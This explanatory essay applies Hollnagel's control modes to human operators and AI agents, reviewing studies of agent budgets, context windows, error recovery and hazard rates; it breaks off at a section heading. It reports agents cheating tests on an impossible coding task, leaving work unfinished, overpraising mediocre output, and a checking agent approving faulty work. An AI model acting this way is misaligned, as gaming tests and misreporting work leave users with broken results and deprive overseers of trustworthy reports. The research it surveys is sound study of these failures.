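A test of the loop would have to vary failure and time separately. In a simulated power station, a researcher could have the standby pump work for a randomly chosen half of the operators and deliver no water for the rest. She would then set deadlines that gave half of each group ample time for the remaining work and the other half too little. Operators with a failed pump would need later deadlines to have the same slack, because they have more left to do.

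If lost time is what lowers the mode, operators with ample time should stay in control even after the pump fails, and those with too little should lose control even if it works. If operators with ample time also lose some control when the pump fails, something else about failing must matter, such as stress or doubt about the plan. Hollnagel might expect a small difference here, because he thought that being closer to the goal makes people feel they have more time. The researcher could check this by asking the operators how long they thought they had left.

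People who know neither the deadline nor the purpose of the study should then assign the control modes, using the 1993 definitions. To find out whether a lower mode leads to further failures, the researcher would also need a later task that doesn't depend on the pump. Otherwise, operators with a broken pump would do worse simply because their plant was in a worse state.

*Stressors, Stress Mitigation, and Recovery in Air Traffic Control Training (2026)* describes a laboratory protocol that could be adapted for such an experiment. Participants first learn a skill and then face a surprise designed to cause distress. Researchers record the electrical activity of participants' brains while they learn and while they adapt to the surprise. The protocol would become a fairly direct test if researchers replaced the surprise with a failed action and gave some participants back the minutes they lost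 to it.

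## What would count as time, goals and feedback for an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, such as repairing a program or researching a question on the web. At each step, the model reads its instructions and the record of earlier steps, then writes its next action, for example a command to run a test. An ordinary program, called the harness, carries out the command and adds the result to the record, which the model reads before acting again. The record grows with each step, but the model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. This limit is called the context window and is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes such a system for the company's Claude models. If the computing environment where the model runs its commands breaks down, the harness passes this on as an error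 message, and the model can try again.

The cycle resembles Hollnagel's, but he devised his control modes for people and their equipment. For example, *A Novel Skill Modeling Approach* (Lenat, Cheminat and colleagues, 2025) draws on them to model welders' skill. Applying the modes to language models is an untested analogy. Time is the hardest part to translate, because an agent can run short of several things.

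### What does a failed action use up?

Clock time matters to an agent only if something changes while it works. If an agent ran the power station, the tank would go on emptying while the model wrote out its reasoning, and Hollnagel's inequality would still apply. If the agent were repairing a faulty program instead, the program would stay the same however long the agent took.

Some tasks only simulate the passage of time. In *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), models managed a warehouse for 24 simulated weeks in 12 turns, with limits on money and storage space. Lin and colleagues call such limits external budgets, because the agent's actions use them up in its environment. The internal budget is the model's own computation, measured mainly in tokens. Each turn covers two weeks, however much the model writes before placing an order. A human operator can't separate the two budgets this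 way, because a minute of thinking also brings her deadline a minute closer.

Developers can also limit an agent's steps, tool calls or spending. Failed actions usually count towards the limit, but not always. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) defines a budget that deducts one unit for each successful tool call and none for failed calls. An agent could therefore fail repeatedly without running short of calls, although it would still use tokens to write them.

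A failure also takes up room in the context window. In an invented example, an agent has room for 60,000 more tokens and writes a 2,000-token change to a program. If the tests pass, they print 200 tokens, but if they fail, they print 10,000 tokens of error messages, which leaves room for 48,000 with the repair still to do. The failure uses more than five times as much room as the success, whereas the operator's attempt to start her pump took about as long whether or not it worked.

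A longer record also makes later steps more expensive, because the model rereads the record at each one. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* that repeated text costs less than new text, which reduces this effect.

| Limit | What a failed action uses up | Can the agent get it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Clock time in a changing environment | The minutes spent on the attempt and the repair | Only by postponing the deadline |
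| Steps or tool calls | Usually at least one, plus those for the repair | Only if someone raises the limit |
| Money | The cost of the attempt, and a little more at each later step | Only if someone raises the limit |
| Context window | Room for the action and its error messages | Yes, by summarising the record |

Developers call this kind of summarising "compaction". It frees room in the context window but loses detail, so the agent may later have to look up some information again.

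### How well do agents judge what they have left?

Hollnagel's subjectively available time corresponds to an agent's estimate of its remaining budget. The estimate matters only relative to how much the agent expects to need.

Lin and colleagues tested how well five models estimate what they need. Each model first worked without a limit on four kinds of task, including the warehouse, a box-pushing puzzle and software repairs. The researchers then replayed each run up to successive turns and asked the same model to give a range for how much more it would use or declare the task impossible. In the best of the 20 combinations of model and task, the range contained the true figure only half the time. In all 20, the models underestimated more often than they overestimated.

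The models were also slow to recognise failure. In runs that failed, they still rated success as feasible more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget had been used, and became much more pessimistic only in the last fifth. Because Lin and colleagues collected the estimates in separate replays, their experiment doesn't show whether a model's estimate affects how it works.

In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) found that six models sometimes made the opposite error on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They gave up and wrote that the solution would exceed their limits, although it would have fit. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks between pegs, one disk at a time. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 12 disks need 4,095.

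A panel of language models marked the attempts that contained such statements. After each attempt, the researchers asked the model how many tokens the solution had required. The model overestimated by about 24% in the marked attempts and underestimated by 19% in the others. So models may often be optimistic, as Lin and colleagues found, but not in the attempts where they write that they will run out.

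Marked attempts were also 15 percentage points less accurate, after adjustment for the model and the number of disks. This comparison is partly circular, like some of the evidence on human control, because when a model writes that the puzzle is too long and stops, the attempt is both marked and wrong. The estimates came after the attempts, so they can't show that overestimating made the models give up.

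A retraining experiment gives better evidence. Igbinedion and colleagues trained one copy of a smaller model on correct solutions that contained no such statements, and another on correct solutions of every kind. With five disks, the original model had solved 23 of 30 puzzles. The first copy solved 25 and the second solved 14. The first copy gained little over the original, but the large gap between the copies suggests that models can learn to give up from their training examples. The puzzle involved no tools, so agents may behave differently.

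### Do agents hurry near a limit?

Developers reported such behaviour before researchers measured it. In *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025), Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it estimated that its context window was nearly full. It did this even with plenty of room left, because it consistently underestimated how many tokens remained. Cognition called this behaviour "context anxiety".

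Cognition reports that the shortcuts stopped when its developers switched on a window of a million tokens but never let the agent use more than 200,000. This is close to giving an operator the same deadline while telling her she has much longer. But Cognition gives no measurements of the shortcuts, with or without the larger window, so the evidence is anecdotal.

An engineer at Anthropic gives a similar account of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which began to wrap up early as it approached what it took to be its context limit. Compaction didn't fix this, so the engineer had to restart the agent with an empty context window. The behaviour had largely disappeared in Opus 4.5, the next model the engineer used. These are anecdotes too, but if the behaviour can disappear in a newer model, hurrying is probably a product of training and not something that every agent does when short of context.

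Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026), in *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, measured how four newer models responded to a warning that their context window was filling up. One task was to answer 90 questions about US federal finances from a large collection of documents. The models could compact their records whenever they chose. With a limit of about 64,000 tokens, Claude Opus 5.5 mostly answered in response to the first warning, while GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro mostly compacted the record and carried on.

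When the limit was tight, Opus also scored lower than it did with automatic compaction, which would make sense if it answered too soon. But the warning was accurate, and an agent that has already found the relevant figures has good reason to answer. Devoto and colleagues don't compare the answers given after a warning with other answers, so we can't tell how many were premature.

Devoto and colleagues had told the models to consider compaction only when the window was 85% full. Without this instruction, Kimi typically first compacted a 128,000-token window when it was 29% full, and Opus at 16%. With windows of this size or larger, Kimi and DeepSeek scored about 8 points lower than with automatic compaction, but GPT and Opus did not. Devoto and colleagues suggest that some models learn to save tokens in training. Kimi's developers, for instance, penalised overly long runs. An agent may therefore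 save tokens out of habit even when it isn't short of them.

Information about a budget can also make an agent do more. Liu and colleagues gave search agents 100 searches and 100 page visits per question. On one set of hard questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged only about 14 searches before stopping. The researchers then showed the agents, after every tool result, how many calls they had used and how many remained. Accuracy rose by between 1 and 2.6 percentage points in all nine combinations of three models and three sets of questions. But the display came with advice on how to use tools at different budget levels, and that advice may account for part of this small gain.

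An agent might also ignore a budget because it hasn't worked out how much is left. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) describes a design that could separate this cause from others. A model has $10,000 to spend on tool calls while it answers 500 questions. In one version, the instructions state how many more calls it can afford. In the other, the model has to calculate that number. For example, if each call costs $40, a model that has made 100 calls has $6,000 left, enough for 150 more. A model that rations its calls only in the first version can respond to a budget but doesn't work out what remains.

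Unlike a human operator, an AI agent can be copied, so a researcher could test Hollnagel's mechanism by starting many copies of an agent from the same record. The researcher would give them all the same budget but tell them different amounts remain. If the analogy holds, copies told they have little left should check their work less and fail more often.

### Instructions, rules and repairs

An agent's goals are mostly written in its context window. A user might ask for a faster search function, and the developer might have added a standing rule never to delete customer data. When an action fails, fixing the problem becomes another goal, which can grow into a project of its own. When two servers tried to use the same port (a numbered connection point on a computer), Cognition's developers saw Sonnet 4.5 write a complicated script instead of stopping one of them.

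An operator who is short of time may knowingly give up a goal, whereas an agent can lose one because a summary leaves it out. Cognition found that Sonnet 4.5 sometimes paraphrased the task in its own notes and omitted important details. In the automatic compaction that Devoto and colleagues used, the harness kept the initial instructions and the ten most recent events word for word. This protects the original request, but a rule that the user adds halfway through could still disappear later.

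The number of goals an agent pursues is therefore a doubtful sign of its control mode, as it was for the airline crews. An agent may stop following a rule because it is short of budget, or because the rule is no longer in the text it reads.

### Tests as feedback

A coding agent can get better feedback than a commander at a forest fire, since it can run a test and read the result at once. But a test checks only what somebody thought to include. The Anthropic engineer asked an agent to build a program for making video games. The result looked right at first, but the characters on the screen didn't respond to the controls.

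The engineer also found that agents confidently praised their own work even when it was mediocre. The engineer set up a second agent to look for faults. It found real ones at first, but then argued that they didn't matter and approved the work.

In Hollnagel's table, poor evaluation of outcomes goes with too little time. The engineer treats leniency and wrapping up early as separate problems, and doesn't attribute leniency to any shortage. So careless checking by an agent is weak evidence that it is hurrying.

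Some agents get no useful feedback until the work is over, because the user looks only at the finished product. The welders that Lenat and colleagues describe have the same difficulty, because nobody can see the quality of a weld directly and the tests that reveal it destroy the weld.

### Where does the comparison fail?

In a static task, thinking doesn't bring a deadline closer. An agent with a generous token budget can evaluate a failed repair as thoroughly as its first attempt, so the failure needn't start Hollnagel's loop. If a developer sets a tight token limit, evaluation again uses up scarce tokens, but the developer can raise that limit, while no one can extend the deadline set by an emptying tank.

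An agent can also hurry without anything like the panic in Hollnagel's loop, for example because its training rewarded short answers. The difference is less clear in at least one model. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes patterns of activity inside Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to 171 emotion words. In a long coding session, the pattern for "desperate" became active when the model noted how quickly it was using up its tokens. The Transmitter reports that the model then wrote "I need to be efficient."

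In another example, the researchers asked the model for a function that had to run impossibly fast. The "desperate" pattern grew stronger after each failed attempt and subsided once the model found a way to cheat the tests. When the researchers artificially strengthened the pattern across a set of similar tasks, the model cheated more often, so the pattern influences behaviour. They don't claim that the model feels anything.

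This rise after failure and fall after success looks a lot like Hollnagel's loop, but the impossible requirement was about how fast the function ran, not how long the agent had to write it. The patterns also mostly reflect what the model is writing at that moment, while an operator's stress can outlast its cause. An observer may not notice the patterns, because the model's reasoning sometimes read as calm and methodical even when the researchers had strengthened the "desperate" pattern.

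The biggest difference is that an agent's mistakes stay in the text it reads next. Suppose an agent misreads the name of a database and copies the wrong name into its notes. It may have plenty of steps, money and room left, but every later action that relies on the notes will go to the wrong database. An operator can hold a false belief too, but in Hollnagel's loop a failure does harm by using up time. The agent's error in this example does harm without using up time. Researchers can test for this possibility by planting errors in an agent's record.

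Failures also make the record longer, and the Anthropic engineer reports that models tend to lose coherence as the context window fills. An agent might therefore do worse after a failure even if it didn't notice a shortage or repeat a mistake. Compaction shortens the record, but it may copy a wrong database name into the summary and leave out the error message that would have shown the name was wrong.

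## Do AI agents lose coherence after early errors?

An AI agent loses coherence when its later steps no longer fit the task or its own earlier work. Some language models make more mistakes when the text they read contains their own earlier mistakes. The clearest evidence for this comes from 2025 models that answered without reasoning first. Agents tested in 2026 recover from many of their errors. It is still unknown whether a failure harms an agent by using up its budget, as Hollnagel's loop would require.

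### Errors planted in a model's record

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a very easy task. Each model received a list of five-letter English words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. At every turn, the model received one word from the list and added that word's number to a running total. All but the two smallest of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested did the first step almost perfectly, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its runs.

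A constant error rate could explain that much. If a model gets each step right 95.5% of the time, its chance of getting 15 in a row is only about 50%. But the models' accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. This might have been either because the record of earlier turns was getting longer or because it was filling up with errors. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, choosing how many were wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. With the number of turns held fixed, the model was less accurate the more errors they planted, an effect they call self-conditioning.

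A turn counted as correct if the model added the new number properly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the decline came from new mistakes, not old ones carried forward. The planted errors also did harm without using up any of the model's budget, since they took up no turns and left nothing to repair.

The effect also appeared in larger models. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, all with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record of their earlier answers was correct, but got worse as the researchers added errors to it. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because developers train language models largely to predict the most likely continuation of a text, and a series of wrong answers is likely to continue with another.

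The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Agents that reason before acting may be much less vulnerable than the main 2025 result suggests, although an agent repairing a program can't ignore its earlier work as easily as a model adding one number.

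Sinha and colleagues also read notes on failed agent runs from three more realistic benchmarks. They judged that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of the failures on GAIA (research questions), 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) and 33% on WebShop (online shopping). These estimates are loose because an agent that repeats a useless search may be copying its earlier mistake, or it may be unable to generate a better next step.

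A model can also carry an old error forward while doing every new step correctly. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B work through a 400-step ledger without reasoning and number each line. The model made no numbering mistakes in 8,000 steps. Serval then added 10 to one of its numbers. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected it. When Serval put the correct count before every later message, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs.

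Under Sinha and colleagues' scoring, each step after the false number would count as correct. If an agent has a wrong database name in its notes, carrying that error forward could do more harm than making new errors slightly more often. Serval also found that a block of irrelevant text before each step made the count fail in all 20 runs without any planted error, so an agent can lose track of its work without first making a mistake.

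### Wrong turns in conversation

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban et al. (2025) compared how 15 models performed when they received an instruction all at once and when they received it piece by piece. Across six kinds of task, performance was 39% lower on average when the instruction came in pieces. They conclude that when models take a wrong turn, they "get lost and do not recover".

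A model that receives its instructions in pieces also has to guess what the user wants before it has all the information. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute the drop in performance to this gap between what users mean and what models infer, not to a loss of ability. The original comparison can't show whether the drop comes from a bad guess itself or from its lasting effects.

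*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with five models, some of them newer. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score fell by 0.14 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.16 for Grok 4.5 and between 0.19 and 0.22 for GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B. The researchers then replaced each of the model's earlier replies in the finished conversations with the word "Acknowledged" and had it write its final answer again.

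This raised the average score from 0.55 to 0.58, which recovers about a seventh of the average drop. Individual results changed a lot in both directions. In tasks with a right or wrong answer, 51% of the failed conversations now succeeded and 15% of the successful ones failed. DeepSeek V3.2 did much worse without its earlier replies. Padding the replacements to the original length made almost no difference, so a shorter record doesn't explain the gain.

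Replacing a model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged" removes its good work along with its mistakes, so the small average gain doesn't measure how much harm the mistakes do. The small gain does suggest that seeing its own earlier replies is not the main reason a model does worse in a piecemeal conversation.

### How often do agents recover?

In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), agents ran a simulated vending machine over a long period. Each sub-task was very simple, but the agents' performance often deteriorated as the run went on. A later version extends the simulation to a full year, according to *AutoVend* (2026). A business is a natural setting for Hollnagel's loop because a bad order uses up cash that the agent needs later. But the bad order also stays in the agent's record, so we can't tell from the business's decline alone whether the lost cash or the record of the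 bad order caused it.

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) had people mark the first mistake in 2,518 agent runs. The runs mostly involved work in computer terminals and software repair, and used models from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi families. After a first mistake, agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never detected the mistake. A step was 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong.

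That ratio comes from pooled records, so differences between models and between tasks could produce much of it, as differences in skill did among the control-room operators. Ten wrong steps in a row can also come from one misunderstanding rather than ten separate lapses. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports an older figure: 90.5% of GPT-4's edits in a coding system called SWE-agent eventually succeeded, but only 57.2% did after a failed edit. This figure has the same weakness as the ratio, because the edits that fail once are probably the harder ones.

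Rahman and colleagues found that recovery depended on the task and the feedback. Software agents often missed their own mistakes but recovered because error messages exposed them. Agents working in a terminal more often noticed that something was wrong but stayed stuck because the feedback didn't help them fix it.

Two other studies measured how many individual errors agents correct. *When to Intervene?* (2026) covers desktop and web tasks, and *ReflectPO* (2026) covers a small model, Qwen3-8B, using tools in long exchanges.

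| Study | What counts as recovery | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | A run with a mistake still solves its task | 30.5% of runs |
| *When to Intervene?*, desktop tasks | The agent corrects the error during the run | 54.8% of errors |
| *When to Intervene?*, web tasks | The agent corrects the error during the run | 32.8% of errors |
| *ReflectPO* | The agent later corrects a wrong step | 18.7% of wrong steps |

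The studies define errors and recovery too differently for anyone to rank the agents by these figures. But recovery was usually quick. In the desktop tasks, agents corrected 73% of the errors they visibly recognised within two further steps, although the slowest recovery took 78 steps.

Measuring the effect of one error requires starting the same agent from matching points before and after it. Lim, Jang and colleagues (2026) did this in *AndroidFlux* for agents operating a phone. They took 312 recorded runs in which an agent had made a first, recoverable error, restored the phone and the record to a given step, and let other models take over. The table shows how often some of these models completed the task.

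| Model | Starting just before the error | Starting just after it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62% | 58% |
| Gemini Flash 3.8 | 58% | 62% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 46% | 43% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 35% | 32% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 37% | 29% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 40% | 27% |
| Gemini Flash 3.5 Computer Use | 58% | 40% |

One error changed the scores of the strongest general models by about four points or not at all (the apparent gain for Gemini Flash 3.8 is probably noise). Two models specialised for operating screens lost much more. So a single recoverable error rarely makes a good current model fail, although several in a row still might.

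Lim and colleagues also found that, averaged across the models, an error within the first three steps lowered performance by 8.8 points, while one after seven or more steps lowered it by 3.4. If errors did harm mainly by using up steps, a late error should do more harm, because the agent has fewer steps left. The result is only weak evidence against this budget explanation, since the early and late errors came from different runs.

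### Could the chance of failure simply be constant?

Long tasks may fail more often just because they offer more opportunities to fail. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that its chance of failing in the next short stretch is the same however far it has got. Its success rate then falls like the amount of a radioactive substance. If h is the half-life, the chance of completing a task of length t is

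S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Length here is the time a skilled person would need for the task, not the agent's own working time. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes half of all one-hour tasks and a quarter of all two-hour tasks. To find the length it completes 80% of the time, set S(t) to 0.8:

t = h × log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 0.32h

The agent should therefore complete tasks of about 19 minutes with 80% reliability. Early trouble that the agent survives doesn't affect its later chances, so no loop is involved.

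Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model of 2026, doesn't fit this prediction. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts about the future, gave its 80% length as 3 hours 6 minutes. In May, METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, had put its 50% length at 16 hours or more. The 80% length is therefore at most 0.19 times the 50% length, well below the predicted 0.32.

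A ratio of 0.19 between the 80% and 50% lengths means that success starts to fall early and then declines slowly, as if an agent became less likely to fail the further it got. If failures made further failures more likely, the hazard would rise during a task and the ratio would be higher. The agent would get through most short tasks, and its success would then drop steeply, so the two lengths would be close together. For example, a constant hazard gives a ratio of 0.32, but a hazard that grew in proportion to the time elapsed would give the square root of that, or about 0.57.

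In February 2026, Ord himself concluded from later data that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate" and that their hazard declines as a task goes on (quoted in Zhao, 2026, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*).

A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose that half the tasks at every length are easy, with a half-life of 64 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 2 hours. The hazard is constant within each task.

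| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 hours | 98% | 62% | 80% |
| 7.4 hours | 92% | 8% | 50% |

The ratio is 1.4 / 7.4, or 0.19. The hard tasks bring the average down early. By 7.4 hours the agent fails nearly all of them, so most of its successes are on easy tasks and the average falls slowly after that. An analyst who saw only the averages would think the hazard had declined, although it never changed in any task.

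Zhao shows that this holds generally for the kind of curve METR fits. If the ratio is a quarter or less, the curve could have come from a mixture of tasks with constant hazards or from a suitable mixture of tasks with rising hazards. A low ratio is therefore not evidence for or against the idea that errors make further errors more likely.

The Mythos ratio is also uncertain. METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the 50% length is at the edge of what it can measure. For the ratio to be 0.32, that length would have to be about 9.6 hours, which would mean a large error in the estimate. But the 80% length is uncertain too. Zhao cites an analysis by Jonas Moss in which allowing for random differences in task difficulty changed the 80% lengths by about a factor of ten.

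Repeated runs of the same task provide more information. If the hazard is constant within a task, the chance that two attempts at a one-hour task both succeed should equal the chance that one attempt at a two-hour task of the same kind succeeds. If the hazard rises with time, the two short attempts are more likely to succeed, because neither reaches the second hour, when the hazard is higher.

Zhao applied this comparison to METR's published runs and found no clear case of a declining hazard. In the older of two data sets, the five strongest models, including o3 and GPT-5, showed signs of a rising hazard. In the newer set, those signs disappeared for all ten of the strongest models when Zhao used only the tasks that METR had timed people on. Even a real rise might occur because longer tasks are harder for an agent than the time people need for them suggests. Zhao also assumes that repeated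 runs of a task are independent and that the mix of difficulty is the same at every length.

The hazard can also look constant when there is a loop. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* models an agent as clean, contaminated by an uncorrected error, or failed. At each step, a clean agent has a 3% chance of making an error, and a contaminated one has a 5% chance of failing for good. Suppose a contaminated agent also has a 20% chance of recovering at each step. The hazard starts at zero, because the agent has to make an error before it can fail, but levels off at just over 0.5% within about ten steps. Over hundreds of steps, the success curve would look much like Ord's, even though every failure in this model begins with an uncorrected error.

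An agent's chance of error per step can also differ between skills. In Serval's ledger task, the model had to keep a count and recognise entries it had seen before. Its error rate at recognising entries rose from 0.2% to 1.1% per step after step 200, while its count stayed perfect. Pooled success rates average over tasks, models and skills, so they can't show whether one error makes the next more likely.

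### A test that could separate budget from visibility

An agent that makes an error has less budget left and a mistake in its record. To separate the effects of the two, a researcher could stop an agent mid-task and make many copies of its record and environment. In half the copies, she would insert a mistaken action followed by its repair, and in the other half, neutral text of the same length. The environment and the remaining work would be the same in every copy.

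She would then vary the budget. Half the copies in each group might have 60 steps left, and the other half 40, as if the error and its repair had used up 20. Every copy would be told the true number. The two explanations predict different results:

| | 60 steps left | 40 steps left |
|---|---|---|
| No error in the record | Neither explanation predicts extra errors | Hollnagel's loop predicts extra errors |
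| Error visible in the record | Context contamination predicts extra errors | Both explanations predict extra errors |

The researcher shouldn't rely on how many copies finish the task. A copy with a budget of 40 steps may finish less often than one with 60 simply because it stops sooner. She should instead count the errors and checks in the first 20 steps after the copies resume, before either budget runs out. She could also insert five errors instead of one, because the effect that Sinha and colleagues found grew with the share of wrong answers.

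Repairing the environment is essential. If the researcher hid an error but left its effects in place, the agent would have a false record rather than a clean one. The researcher could leave the damage in place for a separate group to measure how much the repair work itself reduces the agent's performance.

*When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) uses a similar method. It compares paired runs that start from the same task state and keep the environment the same, but show the agent current, outdated or missing information. The experimenters also choose how many actions the agent takes before it can try to recover. This delay uses up steps, so the design would come close to the proposed test if some agents got those steps back.

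### How far have experiments separated the two?

On the effect of visible errors, Sinha and colleagues' experiments with planted errors already supply the left-hand column of the table. Their models had plenty of turns but still did worse when errors were visible, unless they reasoned first. Experiments with newer models show that a visible error can also help.

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, stopped agents at 319 points where they had entered a wrong value, such as the wrong venue in a weekly plan. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then took over with different versions of the record of earlier actions. With the original record, they got 50% of the next few values right. Accuracy fell to 44% when the researchers changed the record to show the correct value being entered but left the wrong one in the plan. A note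 that identified the error and gave the correct value raised accuracy to 66%, compared with 51% for a note without content.

So hiding the error made things worse. This result doesn't contradict Sinha and colleagues' findings, because their models had nothing to repair, while these agents needed to know that something was still wrong. It also doesn't test context contamination, because the cleaned record was false.

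In a second experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues stopped agents just after they had changed a database. They varied whether the change had really taken effect and, separately, whether the record reported success or failure. The agents then completed the whole task in the following share of runs:

| | Record reports success | Record reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| The change took effect | 49% | 38% |
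| The change did not take effect | 28% | 45% |

Research on people lacks a comparison between actions that a researcher makes fail and actions that work, but two of these cells come close to one. Agents completed the task 45% of the time when their action failed and their record truthfully reported the failure, and 49% of the time when the action worked. A visible failure therefore lowered the completion rate by only about 3.5 percentage points.

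The agents also had plenty of room to recover, since the 30-step limit stopped only 4 of the 1,040 runs. Hollnagel would expect a failure to do little harm when there is that much room, so the result fits his account, but it is equally consistent with budget having no effect on how agents work. Distinguishing between these explanations would require repeating the experiment with a limit that leaves hardly any room for a second attempt.

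The limit was much tighter in the first experiment, where 71% of the runs used all 24 steps. But running out of steps didn't cause the difference between the versions of the record, because runs with the truthful note were already well ahead after six steps, when nearly all the runs were still going. Pakhomov and colleagues gave every run in an experiment the same limit, so their results don't show what effect a smaller one would have had.

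Other experiments varied the budget but did not plant errors. In *R³-Bench* (2026), models divided one budget among several problems. Many kept the same strategy after receiving feedback from their tools. When the budget was very tight, most models missed solvable problems mainly because they had spent the budget on others. This is poor allocation, like a person spending too long on one alarm, and it differs from the hurried work that Hollnagel's loop requires.

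Agents may not react to a shrinking budget unless someone draws their attention to it. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) compares agents that saw the seconds remaining at every turn with agents that saw only a reminder to act with urgency. The reminder changed behaviour more. In the proposed test, copies with 40 steps might likewise read the number and work as before. The researcher should therefore add a group that has 60 steps and a warning to hurry. If only that group makes more errors, urgency can disrupt an agent's work, but losing budget doesn't create urgency by itself.

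## How can control be regained?

An operator who has lost ten minutes to a failed pump can try to gain time, reduce her work, get better information or follow an existing plan. Each of these takes time, so she has good reason to start while she still has some to spare.

### Gaining time

The most direct remedy is to put the process into a state where it can safely wait. The power-station operator can lower the station's output so that the boiler draws less water, and a pilot can circle near the airport while the crew works out what is wrong. In the three-step example, four extra minutes restored the operator's original chance of finishing. Several of the 747 crews also gave themselves more time before landing.

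Waiting reduces output or uses up fuel, and a state that is safe at first may not stay safe. In January 1990, a Boeing 707 of the Colombian airline Avianca ran out of fuel and crashed at Cove Neck, near New York, after spending more than an hour in holding patterns. A crew that decides to hold therefore has to work out how long it can hold. Some processes can't be paused. A forest fire keeps spreading while the commander decides what to do, and an aircraft without thrust keeps descending.

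Setting up the pause also takes time. If the operator needs 3 minutes to lower the output, and the tank then lasts 4 minutes longer, she gains only 1 minute.

### Doing less or handing work over

Feigh and Pritchett report in *Design of Multi-mode Support Systems for Airline Operations* that an airline's operations manager may run the entire fleet an hour behind schedule on a day with major disruptions. The flights are late, but she makes one decision instead of dozens.

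She can also give some of her goals to a colleague rather than abandon them. Feigh and colleagues point to air traffic control, where a controller who can no longer manage the traffic gets a second controller to work with her. They suggest that without this help she would drop from tactical to opportunistic control, though they didn't test it. A handover also takes time, because the colleague needs a briefing. A briefing that takes 3 minutes and saves 10 over the next half hour is worthwhile, but not for someone who has to act within 2 minutes.

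Malakis, Kontogiannis and Kirwan (2010) write in *Managing emergencies and abnormal situations in air traffic control (part I)* that researchers have studied controllers' errors much more than the strategies controllers use in abnormal situations. That paper covers taskwork, and *Managing emergencies and abnormal situations in air traffic control (part II)* covers teamwork. To stay in control, a controller has to manage her own actions, transfer aircraft to the next sector, coordinate with colleagues, and find another way of working if the usual one breaks down.

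Suppose a pilot reports smoke in the cabin. An air traffic controller might move other aircraft out of the way and ask the neighbouring sector to delay new arrivals, which leaves her fewer aircraft to watch. If she doesn't know whether the pilot can maintain altitude, she can ask, which takes up his attention, or she can accept the uncertainty and leave more space around the aircraft. When she transfers an aircraft to the next sector, there is a risk that each controller thinks the other is responsible for it and nobody watches it.

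### Keeping watch on the wider situation

A person busy with one alarm may not notice that the weather is getting worse. A colleague who stays out of the immediate work can notice it and tell her how much time is left. This corrects her estimate of the available time, on which her control mode depends.

*Air Traffic Controllers' Control Strategies in the Terminal Area Under Off-Nominal Conditions* describes a simulation in which a supervisor managed the schedules and assisted the controllers. The researchers introduced events that disrupted the arrival schedule so badly that controllers could no longer create the necessary delays just by slowing aircraft down. They studied which strategies and tools the supervisor used.

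Using one person as an observer leaves one fewer for the hands-on work. The observer also needs regular updates, and she stops observing as soon as somebody asks her to deal with an alarm.

### Following a ready plan

A procedure saves an operator from comparing options, but whoever wrote it must have foreseen the situation. Airline operations managers often can't rely on detailed procedures because their problems rarely recur in the same form. Feigh and Pritchett (2007), in *Airline Command and Control*, give the example of an aircraft with mechanical trouble in Cleveland on a Tuesday night. If the same aircraft had the same fault there a week later, the weather, reserve crews and spare aircraft would all be different.

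In *Human capability to cope with unexpected events*, a review for the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority, Paries and Somvang (2017) conclude that the more people train to follow set patterns, the more an unexpected situation may destabilise them. They describe simulations and decision games as ways to practise for surprises. Computer tools can also help people make sense of a confusing situation, but they mainly suit situations where time isn't critical, so they would help least when control is most at risk.

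### Different help for different modes

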